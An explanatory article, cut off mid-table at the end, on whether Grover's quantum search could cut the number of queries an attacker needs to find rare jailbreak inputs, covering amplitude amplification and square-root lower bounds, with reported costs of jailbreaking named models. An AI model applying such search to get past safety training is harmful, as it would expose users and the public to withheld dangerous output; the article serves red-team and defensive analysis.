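# Quantum search for rare jailbreaks and adversarial inputs: does Grover's speedup break red-team query budgets?

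## What does it mean to search a model for rare failing inputs?

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to withhold certain outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, and then test how well the training worked. Much of that testing involves trying inputs and counting failures, so a test of ten thousand inputs will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million. Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers that Lov Grover published in 1996, finds a rare item in roughly the square root of the number of steps that trial and error needs. An attacker who could run it against a language model might therefore find failures missed by a test whose size was chosen on the assumption that attackers search by trial and error.

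### Jailbreaks, adversarial examples and red teams

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to withhold. The model refuses the plain request but answers when the same request is reworded or surrounded by other text. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a model can behave well on average over its training data and still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs, and that an adversary who chooses the inputs makes the rare ones much more likely.

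The term adversarial example is older and comes mostly from work on image classifiers. It means an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but makes the model give a wrong answer. *Quantum Robustness Verification* (2022) describes the altered input as lying within a small distance ε of the original, a change that people often cannot see in an image. A jailbreak need not be close to any harmless prompt, but in both cases someone is deliberately searching for inputs that would rarely turn up by chance.

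Red teaming is the same search with a protective aim. Testers play the attacker and report what they find so that the developer can fix it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) reports what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Classical search is enough for models that can be jailbroken that cheaply. Quantum search becomes relevant only when testers have found nothing and must judge how much further an attacker would have to search.

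The natural unit for "how much further" is the query, which is one use of the model. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) ranks attackers by the number of queries they can make. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, but approaches a white-box attacker, who knows the model's function exactly, as the number of queries grows.

### The formal problem

Let x be a prompt and r a random seed, the string of random bits that the model uses when it samples its answer. For a given x and r the model always produces the same output. A judge, meaning any procedure that decides whether an output counts as a failure, then returns a single bit. Model and judge together make up one function:

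f(x, r) = 1 if the model, on prompt x with seed r, produces the forbidden output, and f(x, r) = 0 otherwise.

A failing input is a prompt, or a prompt together with a seed, for which f equals 1. Now choose a distribution D over prompts and draw the seed at random. The failure probability is the chance that one draw fails:

p = Pr[f(x, r) = 1], with x drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton study the same quantity without r, because they have their models always pick the likeliest next token, which removes the randomness.

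The value of p depends on both the model and the input distribution. Wu and Hilton test their small models on eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters and strings of English words. An output that is very rare under one distribution can be common under another. A failure rate of "once in a million" therefore means little unless we know which distribution the testers sampled from, and an attacker can sample from a different one.

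Failures can be rare because few prompts trigger them or because each prompt triggers them only occasionally. For a fixed prompt, the elicitation probability is the chance over seeds that the model produces the forbidden output, and p is the average of this probability over all the prompts in D. Suppose one model fails every time on one prompt in a million, and another fails one time in a million on every prompt. Both have p = 0.000001. Repeating a single prompt will eventually make the second model fail, but will almost certainly never make the first fail. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make this distinction in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, which studies failures across repeated samples from a given prompt, whereas earlier work studied failures across inputs.

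### Why blind sampling takes about 1/p tries

Blind sampling means drawing inputs from D one after another and using nothing about the model except the judge's verdicts. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = one in a million, that formula gives the following:

| Tries | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
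| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

Finding the first failure takes 1/p tries on average, here a million. Ten thousand tries without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about three in ten thousand. Wu and Hilton point out that when p is well under 1/n, n tries almost always produce zero failures, whether the true value is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They ran their models on 2³² random samples, over four billion, to learn the true probabilities of outputs that occur between once in a hundred thousand and once in a billion inputs. This was feasible only because the models have at most four layers.

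Reichherzer and colleagues also needed many samples when they studied a larger model with a realistic fault. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, to compare two secret tokens in constant time. The model fails when it uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples per model typically contained no failures, before or after fine-tuning, so the researchers could not tell from them whether fine-tuning had helped. Measuring both failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand samples.

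### Qubits, amplitudes and interference

*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (Watrous, 2025) begins with ordinary uncertainty. If someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand, an onlooker knows only that heads and tails each have probability ½. When the hand is lifted, the onlooker sees one face, and the probability of that face becomes 1.

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Two numbers describe it too, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1, but these numbers are amplitudes, which can be negative or, more generally, complex. The squares of their sizes add up to 1. A qubit is in a superposition when both amplitudes are nonzero. Measuring it gives a single value, with probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size, and destroys the superposition. *QANTIS* (2026) gives the general rule that a register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string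 of n bits. Twenty qubits therefore have enough amplitudes to assign one to each of a million prompts.

Amplitudes can cancel when added because, unlike ordinary probabilities, they can be negative. This adding and cancelling is called interference. In a two-input example, inputs 0 and 1 each start with amplitude 1/√2, and a query flips the sign of any failing input's amplitude. A standard operation called the Hadamard gate then turns amplitudes (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). If neither input fails, (1/√2, 1/√2) becomes (1, 0), and measurement yields 0 with certainty. If only the second fails, (1/√2, −1/√2) becomes (0, 1), and if only the first fails, (−1/√2, 1/√2) becomes (0, −1). Measurement yields 1 with certainty in both cases. A single query therefore distinguishes "neither fails" from "exactly one fails", although it does not reveal which input fails. A tester who tries the inputs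 in turn may need two queries.

With four inputs, interference can also locate the failure. Suppose only the third input fails. The query flips the sign of that input's amplitude. A second operation then reflects every amplitude about the average of all four, replacing each amplitude a with twice the average minus a. The average after the query is ¼, so each a becomes ½ − a.

| Amplitude of | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
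|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| After the query | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| After the reflection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Measurement now yields input 3 with certainty, after one query. A single classical try would have found it one time in four. Had we measured straight after the query, all four inputs would still have been equally likely, because −½ and ½ have the same square.

The two steps work unusually well with four inputs. With one failing input among a million, they raise its amplitude from one thousandth to about three thousandths, which raises its chance of appearing from one in a million to about nine in a million. Grover's algorithm repeats the steps until the chance is close to 1.

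### Classical and coherent queries

In a classical query, the user sends one input and receives one definite answer, as in every ordinary use of a chatbot. A coherent query applies f to a superposition of many inputs at once, without any measurement or record that would destroy the superposition.

*Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) treats f as an oracle, a black box that evaluates the function, counting each use as one unit. The oracle acts on an input x and an answer bit b. It leaves x unchanged and replaces b with b ⊕ f(x), where ⊕ is addition modulo 2, so b flips if x fails and stays the same otherwise. If b starts in a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2, flipping it reverses the sign of the whole term, which produces the sign change in the examples above.

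The box must leave no trace of its calculation except the answer bit. Amplitudes cancel only between paths that end in exactly the same state, and leftover intermediate results that differ between inputs put those paths in different states. Uncomputing fixes this by running the calculation backwards to erase the intermediate results while keeping the answer bit. A language model generates an enormous number of intermediate results to produce a single token, and all of them would have to be erased. A server log that recorded the prompt would also prevent the interference.

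After a coherent query, the superposition contains each of the million inputs paired with its own verdict. In this sense a quantum computer tries every possibility at once, as popular accounts often say. But measurement returns only one input, at random, and the chance that it is a failing one is p. The attacker could have made the same random draw classically with fewer resources. Bennett and colleagues work through this case for a single marked string among all strings of n bits and find a success chance of 1/2ⁿ, the same as for one classical guess. Any advantage has to come from interference that happens after the query and before the measurement.

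### The worry and its conditions

Suppose a red team draws a million inputs and sees no failure. It concludes that p is probably below three in a million, and that a classical attacker facing that rate would need hundreds of thousands of attempts, enough to be expensive and attract notice. An attacker with coherent queries would need on the order of 1/√p, which is several hundred. At p = one in a trillion, the number of attempts falls from about a trillion to about a million, which has half as many zeros. The attacker needs no insight into the model, because the speedup is proven for any function f. If better safety training makes failures rarer, both attackers need more queries, but the ratio between their query counts, itself about 1/√p, grows.

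Searches of the research literature up to early December 2026 found no work on this exact question. The closest paper, *Quantum enhanced rare event discovery and sampling* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), mentions AI safety as a motivation but does not cover jailbreaks. Its algorithm looks for events whose own probability is below a threshold, without a judge to flag them, whereas someone searching for jailbreaks has a judge and does not care how probable each prompt is. *Using Quantum Computers to Speed Up Dynamic Testing of Software* (2022) proposes using Grover's algorithm to find inputs that make ordinary programs fail. Research in quantum adversarial machine learning mostly addresses other problems, such as attacks on classifiers that themselves run on quantum computers, which *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) examines.

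The worry depends on four conditions, one of which is coherent access. The attacker must be able to run the model and the judge on superpositions, and also in reverse. Tang and Wright (2025) proved in *Amplitude amplification and estimation require inverses* that the general speedup for brute-force search holds only for efficiently invertible processes.

The attacker also needs a reliable way to judge outputs. In the token-comparison test of Reichherzer and colleagues, a parser detects faulty code and always gives the same result for the same output. It is harder to judge reliably whether a page of chemistry would help a poisoner, and *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) warns that Grover-type searches fail easily when the oracle's answers are random.

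The search must also have little structure that an attacker can use, because the square-root saving is measured against blind sampling and a classical attacker may have a better method. An attacker who learns from every refusal, for example, is not sampling blindly. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (MBZUAI, 2025) describes work by Masahiro Kaneko and Tim Baldwin that ties the speed of an attack to the number of bits of information the model leaks with each answer.

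Finally, the hardware must be able to run the search. *Quantum amplification of improbable futures* (Catt, 2026) tested rare-event amplification on IBM's Kingston quantum computer, using a toy process with five states. For two steps of the process, a circuit that marked the rare outcomes from a precomputed list produced them in 68.4% of runs, compared with 43.5% for a control. At three steps, the circuit used about 1,170 two-qubit gates, and the measured effect had the opposite sign from the prediction. Searching a language model this way would take a far larger circuit, because a model such as Qwen3-8B performs billions of multiplications for every token it produces.

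## How does Grover's algorithm find a rare input with fewer queries?

*A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) introduces the problem with a phone directory whose names are in random order. Someone reading through it must look at half the names to have an even chance of finding the right one. For a million names, that means 500,000 look-ups, while Grover's algorithm needs about 390. In a search for jailbreaks, the directory is a list of prompts, or of prompts paired with random seeds, and the entry to find is an input that makes the model fail.

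The algorithm repeats the two operations that found one failing input among four. With a million inputs, it takes hundreds of rounds. The number of rounds has to be right, because extra rounds reverse the effect of earlier ones.

### The steps of the algorithm

Suppose the list holds N inputs, numbered with strings of n bits so that N = 2ⁿ, and a fraction p of them fail. The algorithm runs as follows:

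1. Set n qubits to 0 and apply a Hadamard gate to each. Every input now has the same amplitude, 1/√N. For about a million inputs this takes only 20 gates.
2. Flip the sign of every failing input's amplitude. This takes one coherent query.
3. Reflect the amplitudes about the starting state, which here means replacing each amplitude a with twice the average minus a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times, measure the qubits, and check the resulting input with an ordinary classical query.

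Grover's algorithm does step 3 without the model. It first applies the Hadamard gates again, which would turn the starting state back into all zeros. It then flips the sign of every string except all zeros and applies the Hadamard gates once more.

With one failing input among a million, the first three rounds raise that input's amplitude from 0.001 to about 0.003, then 0.005, then 0.007. Each early round adds about 0.002, which is twice the average amplitude, or 2/√N. The squares of all the amplitudes must add up to 1, so the other inputs' amplitudes slowly shrink, the average falls, and later rounds add less.

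The square-root saving comes from this steady growth. After 100 rounds the failing input's amplitude is about 0.2, and squaring it gives a 4% chance of measuring that input. A hundred classical tries have a 0.01% chance of finding it. Brassard, Høyer and colleagues (2000) explain in *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation* that each repetition of a classical method adds a roughly constant amount to the probability of success, whereas each quantum round adds a roughly constant amount to the amplitude.

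### Why the rounds add up to a rotation

Throughout the algorithm, all failing inputs share one amplitude and all other inputs share another. Two numbers therefore describe the whole state, however long the list is, and we can draw it as a two-dimensional arrow of length 1. The arrow's horizontal part represents the inputs that do not fail, and its vertical part represents those that do. The square of the vertical part is the chance that a measurement returns a failing input.

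Before the first round that chance is p, so the arrow's height is √p. If θ is the angle between the arrow and the horizontal, then

sin²θ = p.

Watrous explains each round as two reflections of this arrow. The sign flip reverses the arrow's height, which mirrors it in the horizontal axis and turns an angle α into −α. The second operation mirrors the arrow in the line along which it first pointed, at angle θ, and this turns −α into α + 2θ. Every round therefore rotates the arrow by 2θ towards the vertical. It began at θ, so after k rounds its angle is (2k + 1)θ, and

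chance of measuring a failing input = sin²((2k + 1)θ).

Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, obtained the same formula by following the amplitudes from one round to the next. The chance reaches 1 when the arrow is vertical, at an angle of 90 degrees or π/2 radians. Setting (2k + 1)θ equal to π/2 gives k = π/(4θ) − ½. When p is small, θ is almost equal to √p, so the best number of rounds is about

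π/(4√p), or 0.785/√p.

The number of rounds must be whole, so the arrow usually stops slightly short of vertical or slightly past it. Boyer and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds is rounded to the nearest whole number, the chance of missing is at most p. In the four-input example, p is ¼ and θ is 30 degrees, so one round takes the arrow to exactly 90 degrees.

The length of the list affects the number of rounds only through p. Finding a failing input takes as many rounds when there is one in a million as when there are a thousand in a billion. Bennett and colleagues had already proved that no other quantum method can do fundamentally better when the model is a black box.

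### One failing input in a million

For p = one in a million, θ is almost exactly 0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees. The formula then gives the chances below, alongside those of a classical search that makes one try per quantum round.

| Rounds or tries | Quantum chance of a hit | Classical chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 0.01% |
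| 392 | 50% | 0.04% |
| 785 | over 99.9999% | 0.08% |
| 1,178 | 50% | 0.12% |
| 1,570 | 0.00004% | 0.16% |

At 785 rounds, the search misses about four times in a hundred million. An attacker who knew p exactly could remove that risk by making the turn in the last round slightly smaller, as Brassard and colleagues showed.

In the early rounds, the chance of success grows with the square of the number of rounds, so a search loses much of its advantage if it has to restart. One run of 100 rounds succeeds 4% of the time, while ten separate runs of ten rounds use the same number of queries but have only about a 0.4% chance of success in total. Getting the full benefit requires keeping the qubits in superposition for an entire long run.

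Running for too long is just as harmful. After 785 rounds the arrow rotates past the vertical and starts to come down on the other side. At 1,570 rounds it is almost horizontal again, and the chance of measuring a failing input is about a third of what a single random draw would give. *Revisiting fixed-point quantum search* (Li and Li, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Gilles Brassard's comparison with a soufflé, which falls if the cook opens the oven too early and burns if it stays in too long. The attacker cannot check the search's progress, because a measurement would destroy the superposition.

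Stopping somewhat early, and starting again after each miss, reduces the average number of rounds. Boyer and colleagues calculated that the average is lowest when each attempt stops after about 0.583/√p rounds, where the chance of a hit is roughly 84%. When p is one in a million, each attempt takes 583 rounds and the search takes 690 on average, about 12% fewer than the 785 rounds that make success almost certain.

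### When the attacker does not know how many inputs fail

All of these calculations assume that the attacker knows p, which is unlikely for a model in which nobody has yet found a failure. A wrong guess can ruin the search. If an attacker runs 785 rounds, expecting one failing input in a million, but the true figure is four in a million, the starting angle is twice as large as expected. The arrow then rotates twice as fast and is almost horizontal when the run ends. Without a correction for this, the chance of a hit is about one in six million.

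Watrous's simple remedy is to choose the number of rounds at random between 1 and π√N/4. For a million inputs, the upper limit is 785, and the search succeeds more than 40% of the time no matter how many inputs fail, as long as at least one does. But the limit grows with the length of the list, so a trillion inputs would require up to 785,000 rounds even if one input in a million failed.

The method of Boyer and colleagues avoids this by starting with short runs and gradually lengthening them. It keeps a limit m, which starts at 1. The attacker picks a random whole number from 0 to m − 1, runs that many rounds, measures, and checks the result with a classical query. If the result is not a failing input, the attacker multiplies m by 6/5, capping it at √N, and tries again.

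The randomness prevents the search from repeatedly stopping at a bad angle. Averaged over the random choice, the chance of a hit is

½ − sin(4mθ)/(4m sin 2θ).

Once m is at least 1/sin 2θ, which is about 1/(2√p) for small p, this chance is never below ¼. For p = one in a million the threshold is m = 500, which the search reaches after about 35 attempts. Boyer and colleagues bound the expected number of rounds before the threshold at three times its value, here 1,500, and the expected number after it at one and a half times, here 750. In general the expected total is at most about

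9/(4√p), or 2.25/√p.

For p of one in a million, that is 2,250 rounds, a little under three times the 785 needed when p is known. The attacker keeps the square-root saving without having to estimate p.

The limit has to grow slowly for the proof to work. Past the threshold, each attempt fails with probability at most ¾, and the next one uses 6/5 as many queries. The product of ¾ and 6/5 is 0.9, so each further attempt adds fewer expected queries than the one before, and the total stays finite. Any growth factor between 1 and 4/3 keeps the product below 1. Watrous notes that 5/4 works but that doubling the limit each time is too fast.

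*Quantifying Grover speed-ups beyond asymptotic analysis* (Cade, Folkertsma and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on how many times this kind of search runs the function. It counts each coherent query as two runs, the second for uncomputing. The bound also includes the checks after each measurement and allows for search attempts that reach a time limit. If one input in a million fails in a very long list, the bound is about 9,100 runs. Classical sampling takes a million on average, so the guaranteed reduction is about 110-fold, not a thousandfold. By the same bound, classical sampling needs fewer runs whenever more than about one input in 132 fails. An attacker who can jailbreak a model in a hundred random tries therefore has no reason to use this kind of quantum search.

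Without a time limit, the search would run forever if no input failed. Cade and colleagues also analyse a variant for this case. For a list of a million inputs, it takes at most about 7,700 coherent queries to conclude that none fails, with a 5% risk of missing one that does. That number grows with the square root of the list's length, so searching a list of all possible prompts would be impractical. An attacker who had found nothing would then have to decide when to give up, much as a red team does.

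Yoder, Low and Chuang (2014), in *Fixed-point quantum search with an optimal number of queries*, took a different approach and changed the rounds so that the search cannot overshoot. A complex amplitude has a direction as well as a size, and flipping its sign turns that direction by 180 degrees. Yoder and colleagues replace the 180-degree turns with other angles that change from round to round according to a formula. The attacker needs only a lower bound on p. For any true value above the bound, the search succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ², where the attacker chooses δ, after about

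ln(2/δ)/(2√p) rounds,

with the lower bound in place of p. Each round uses the oracle twice, because the answer bit has to be written before the turn and erased after it. For a 90% chance of success at one in a million or above, the formula gives about 920 rounds and 1,840 uses of the oracle. An earlier method of Grover's also avoided overshooting, but its query count grew as 1/p, so it lost the quantum advantage. Li and Li supplied a detailed proof of the mathematical formula on which the angles depend, which Yoder and colleagues had stated without one.

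Which method needs fewer rounds depends on how close the attacker's lower bound is to p. If p is one in 10,000, the search with growing limits takes at most about 225 rounds on average, while a fixed-point search designed for a lower bound of one in a million still takes 920. However, the fixed-point search runs for a number of rounds set in advance and needs no measurement until the end, which makes it useful as part of a larger quantum algorithm.

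### Starting from a prompt generator

So far every input has started with the same amplitude, which would be a poor way to look for jailbreaks because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. If one in 10³⁰ of them caused a failure, a uniform search would take about 800 trillion rounds. A program that generates plausible prompts might produce a failing one far more often, so an attacker would want to start from that program's output.

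Amplitude amplification makes this possible. Brassard and colleagues begin with any quantum procedure A that makes no measurements and turns a register of zeros into a superposition of candidates. Measuring that superposition straight away would return a failing input with probability p. One round of amplification is the operation

Q = −A S₀ A⁻¹ S_f,

which acts from right to left. S_f flips the sign of the failing inputs, using the oracle. A⁻¹ runs the sampler backwards, S₀ flips the sign of the all-zeros state, and A runs the sampler forwards again. The minus sign affects every amplitude equally and has no effect on the measurement. The last three operations reflect the state about the sampler's own output, just as step 3 of Grover's algorithm reflects it about the equal superposition. Grover's algorithm is the special case in which A consists of Hadamard gates.

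The rotation works as before, except that p is now the probability that the sampler produces a failing input, instead of the fraction of all strings that fail. The arrow starts at the angle θ for which sin²θ = p, each round turns it by 2θ, and the chance of a hit after k rounds is sin²((2k + 1)θ). If a prompt generator produces a failing input once in a million draws, about 785 rounds are enough, regardless of how many different prompts it can produce. The method of growing limits also works here, so the attacker does not need to know p.

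An ordinary randomised program that takes a random seed s and returns a prompt G(s) can serve as the sampler. Brassard and colleagues first make the program reversible, which standard techniques do efficiently, so that it keeps the seed and writes the prompt beside it. The search then starts from an equal superposition of seeds. Each prompt's weight is proportional to the number of seeds that produce it, as when the program runs classically. A second set of random bits can supply the seed r that the target model uses to sample its answer, in which case p is the failure probability defined earlier.

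Brassard and colleagues proved that if a classical heuristic of this kind finds a solution in expected time T, a quantum version finds one in expected time proportional to √T. The heuristic could be a skilled attack procedure, as long as it can run reversibly. They also showed how to estimate p with the same rotation, a technique called amplitude estimation.

### What one round costs

Each round runs the sampler once forwards and once backwards, and queries the oracle once. Preparing the initial state takes one more forward run, so k rounds use the sampler k + 1 times and its inverse k times (Ambainis, Kokainis and Vihrovs, 2023, *Improved Algorithm and Lower Bound for Variable Time Quantum Search*). A search of 785 rounds therefore runs the prompt generator 786 times forwards and 785 times backwards, and makes 785 coherent queries.

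Each coherent query takes more work than a classical one because uncomputing requires running the model and the judge a second time, in reverse. Boyer and colleagues counted two look-ups per round for this reason. If one input in a million is a hit, 785 coherent queries require 1,570 runs of the model and judge, half of them in reverse, compared with an average of a million runs for blind classical sampling.

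The attacker could also treat the model as part of the sampler, so that A produces both a prompt and the model's answer, and the oracle contains only the judge. This saves no work, because each round still runs the model once forwards and once backwards, as part of A and A⁻¹.

Differences in answer length further reduce the quantum advantage. A classical tester can move on as soon as the model has refused, but a quantum query handles all the prompts together, so in the standard algorithm every query takes as long as the longest answer. Suppose 99% of prompts lead to refusals of 20 tokens and 1% lead to answers of 1,000 tokens. A classical try then generates about 30 tokens on average, while each run of the model inside a standard quantum query takes as long as generating 1,000.

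An algorithm by Ambainis and colleagues recovers part of this loss. It first gives every input a short time to finish. It then amplifies the inputs that have either been found to fail or not yet finished, allows three times as long, and repeats. Inputs that finish quickly without failing lose amplitude before the long computations begin. The total running time is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared running times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. In the example, the effective length of each run falls from 1,000 tokens to the root mean square of the answer lengths, about 102, before that factor. This is still more than three times the classical average. Ambainis and colleagues also proved that some logarithmic overhead is unavoidable when the running times are not known in advance, as would be the case for a language model's answers.

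## Why can no quantum search do better than the square root?

Every search method described so far needs a number of queries proportional to 1/√p. If a method needed only the cube root of 1/p, an attacker could find a one-in-a-trillion failure with about 10,000 queries instead of about a million. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that no such quantum algorithm is possible for an attacker who learns about the model only from the oracle's answers. Their result is called the BBBV bound.

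Aaronson (2022), in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, dates the bound to 1994, two years before Grover's paper. The preprint proving it is dated December 1996 and the journal version 1997, late enough to cite Grover's algorithm as evidence that the bound was tight. The researchers had wanted to know whether quantum computers could quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. The search for a failing input resembles such a problem because checking a candidate takes only one run of the model and the judge, but finding one that fails may take very long.

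### Query magnitude

The proof tracks how an algorithm distributes its queries among the inputs. Just before each query, the algorithm's state is a superposition whose parts are about to query different inputs. Bennett and colleagues define the query magnitude of an input y as the sum of the squared amplitudes of the parts about to query y. *A Brief Introduction to Quantum Query Complexity* (Hamoudi, 2025) equivalently describes it as the probability of finding y if someone measured the query register at that moment. A classical query to y has magnitude 1 on y and 0 on every other input. The first query of Grover's algorithm on a list of a million inputs has magnitude one in a million on each.

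These magnitudes are probabilities, so they add up to 1 for each query. Over T queries they add up to T, an average of T/N for each of the N inputs. An algorithm can give some inputs more than others, but it cannot favour the failing input without information about where that input is.

### The hybrid argument

Consider two runs of the same algorithm. In the first run no input fails, and in the second exactly one input, y, fails. An algorithm that can find y must end the two runs in clearly different states, since otherwise no measurement could tell them apart. The proof limits how quickly the states can separate:

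1. Both runs start in the same state, so the distance between them is zero.
2. Between queries, both runs apply the same operations. Quantum operations preserve distances, as rotations and reflections do, so these steps cannot separate the states.
3. A query acts differently in the two runs only on the part of the state that is querying y. If y has query magnitude q at that moment, this part has length √q, and reversing its sign moves it by 2√q. Each query therefore adds at most 2√q to the distance.
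4. For a given total magnitude on y, these additions are largest when every query contributes equally. An input with the average total of T/N then has magnitude 1/N in each query, and each query adds at most 2/√N. After T queries the distance is at most 2T/√N.
5. Two states that a measurement can reliably tell apart must be at least some fixed distance from each other, however long the list is. T must therefore be of order √N.

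The magnitudes in steps 3 and 4 come from the first run, in which nothing fails. That run contains no information about y, so the algorithm distributes its queries the same way for every choice of y, and we can average over all N choices.

Hamoudi works out the constants for an algorithm that must be right at least two times in three. The final states must then be at least ⅓ apart, which gives T ≥ √N/6, or at least 167 queries for a list of a million. The name "hybrid" refers to another way of presenting the proof, which uses a series of runs where one oracle answers the first few queries and the other answers the rest. Neighbouring runs differ in a single answer, and the proof adds up these small differences.

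With a million inputs and 100 queries, the average input has a total magnitude of 0.0001, and making it fail moves the final state by at most 0.2. Perfectly distinguishable states are perpendicular, which puts them about 1.41 apart. An algorithm can do better on particular inputs, but only on a limited number of them. Zalka shows in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that the squared distances, summed over all possible positions of the failing input, total at most 4T² for T queries. For 100 queries that is 40,000, so at most 40,000 of the million positions can move the final state by a distance of 1 or more.

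A similar argument applies to classical search, but without the square root. A tester who makes T random tries has tried y with probability about T/N, and otherwise the two runs are identical. Hamoudi compares classical and quantum search by the chance that measuring the query register at a randomly chosen step gives y. This chance must be of order 1/T for a successful classical algorithm, but it can be as low as about 1/(36T²) for a quantum one.

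### What a few queries can achieve

Bennett and colleagues also estimated the chance of success when an attacker can make only a small number of queries, k, to search a list of 2ⁿ strings with one hit. Classical search succeeds with probability k/2ⁿ, and quantum search with about 4k²/2ⁿ. In a list of 2⁴⁰ strings, roughly a trillion, 1,000 classical queries have about a 1 in 1.1 billion chance of finding the hit, and 1,000 quantum queries have about a 1 in 275,000 chance.

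The ratio between the two estimates is 4k, so the quantum advantage starts small and grows with every query. Bennett and colleagues explain that a single query could make a large difference only if much of the amplitude were already on the failing input, which is impossible while its location is unknown. *Strong Selective and List-Decoding Direct Product Theorems for Quantum Query Complexity* (2026) gives a short proof that the chance of finding the failing input after T queries is at most about (2T + 1)²/N. With only 50 queries, a quantum attacker's chance of success is therefore at most about 200 times the classical chance.

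### Why Grover's algorithm is exactly optimal

The hybrid argument shows that T must grow as √N but does not determine the exact constant. If an algorithm must succeed with near certainty on a list of a million inputs, the argument shows that it needs at least √(N/2), or 707, queries, while Grover's algorithm uses 785. Dohotaru and Høyer point out in *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (2008) that bounds of this kind do not rule out an algorithm that is, for example, 10% faster than Grover's.

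Zalka closed the gap by finding the step that makes the bound looser than it needs to be. Each query shifts the state slightly, and step 4 adds up the lengths of the shifts as though they all pointed in the same direction. But every quantum state has length 1, so the states lie on the surface of a sphere, and a path along the surface is longer than a straight line through the interior. A search algorithm makes the best use of its queries when the states are evenly spaced along an arc, which is exactly the spacing that the rotation in Grover's algorithm produces.

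Grover's algorithm finds a single failing input with probability sin²((2T + 1)θ) after T queries, and no quantum algorithm can do better for any T up to about π√N/4. Measuring some qubits midway and using the results to choose the next steps does not help, because quantum hardware could make the same choices without a measurement or extra queries. The proof counts only queries, so the same limit applies to an attacker with unlimited computing power between queries.

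### The bound in terms of failure probability

A model may have many failing inputs. Boyer and colleagues extended the argument to a list in which t of the N inputs fail, at random positions. Any quantum algorithm that finds one of them with probability at least ½ needs, on average, about sin(π/8) × √(N/t) queries or more. Since t/N is the failure probability p, this is

0.38/√p.

The same formula applies to the random seeds of a prompt generator, as long as the attacker has no idea which seeds lead to a failure.

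Buhrman and de Wolf, in *Lower Bounds for Quantum Search and Derandomization*, reached the same square-root limit by a different method, for algorithms that must work whenever at least t inputs fail. They also showed that the quadratic saving applies when raising a tiny chance of success to a good one, but not when raising a good chance to near certainty. If half of all inputs fail, k classical tries reduce the risk of missing every failure to one in 2ᵏ. Buhrman and de Wolf proved that a quantum computer also needs a number of queries proportional to k to reach that risk, so it saves at most a constant factor.

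The following calculation uses Zalka's formula for one failing input in a list of length 1/p, and compares it with independent classical draws.

| Failure probability | Classical tries for a 50% chance | Fewest quantum queries for a 50% chance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 39 | 180-fold |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 | 393 | 1,800-fold |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 3,927 | 18,000-fold |
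| 1 in a trillion | 690 billion | 393,000 | 1.8 million-fold |

The third column gives defenders a guarantee against black-box search. No future quantum algorithm can reduce those numbers, so a developer who knew p could work out how many queries even the best attacker would need. Failures must be much rarer to guarantee the same number of queries against a quantum attacker as against a classical one. For an attacker to need a million queries for an even chance of success, p must be below about one in 1.4 million against a classical attacker and below about one in 6.5 trillion against a quantum one.

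Cryptographers already rely on this reasoning. A 128-bit key for the AES cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a quantum search needs about 2⁶⁴ queries, and doubling the key length raises that to about 2¹²⁸. A model developer has no equivalent of a longer key. Cipher designers also know how many keys there are, whereas a red team has to estimate p from tests that may contain no failures.

The guarantee also weakens when the attacker has a good idea of where to look. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) considers an attacker who uses information leaked from a device to rank the possible keys by likelihood. The paper applies Zalka's theorem to the top of the ranking and finds that the number of queries grows with the square root of the correct key's rank, not the total number of keys. If an attacker could rank prompts in a similar way, they would have far fewer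 prompts to search.

### Why extra machines help so little

In a classical search, a hundred testers who each take a different hundredth of the list finish in a hundredth of the time one tester would need, with no more tries in total. Quantum search loses part of its advantage when an attacker divides it up, because a short run gains less from each query than a long one.

Zalka proved that no arrangement of parallel machines avoids this loss. If S machines query their oracles simultaneously, T times in a row, the total query magnitude is ST, and the hybrid argument limits the sum of the squared distances to 4ST². The machines can therefore cover only about ST² inputs between them, while one machine making all ST queries in sequence could cover about S²T². Using K times as many machines reduces the search time by a factor of only √K. This holds even if the machines share entangled states,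 a quantum form of correlation that ordinary networked computers cannot have. Splitting the list into S equal parts and running Grover's algorithm separately on each is as good as any other method.

For one failing input among a million, splitting the list has the following effect:

| Machines | Inputs per machine | Quantum rounds per machine | Quantum rounds in total |
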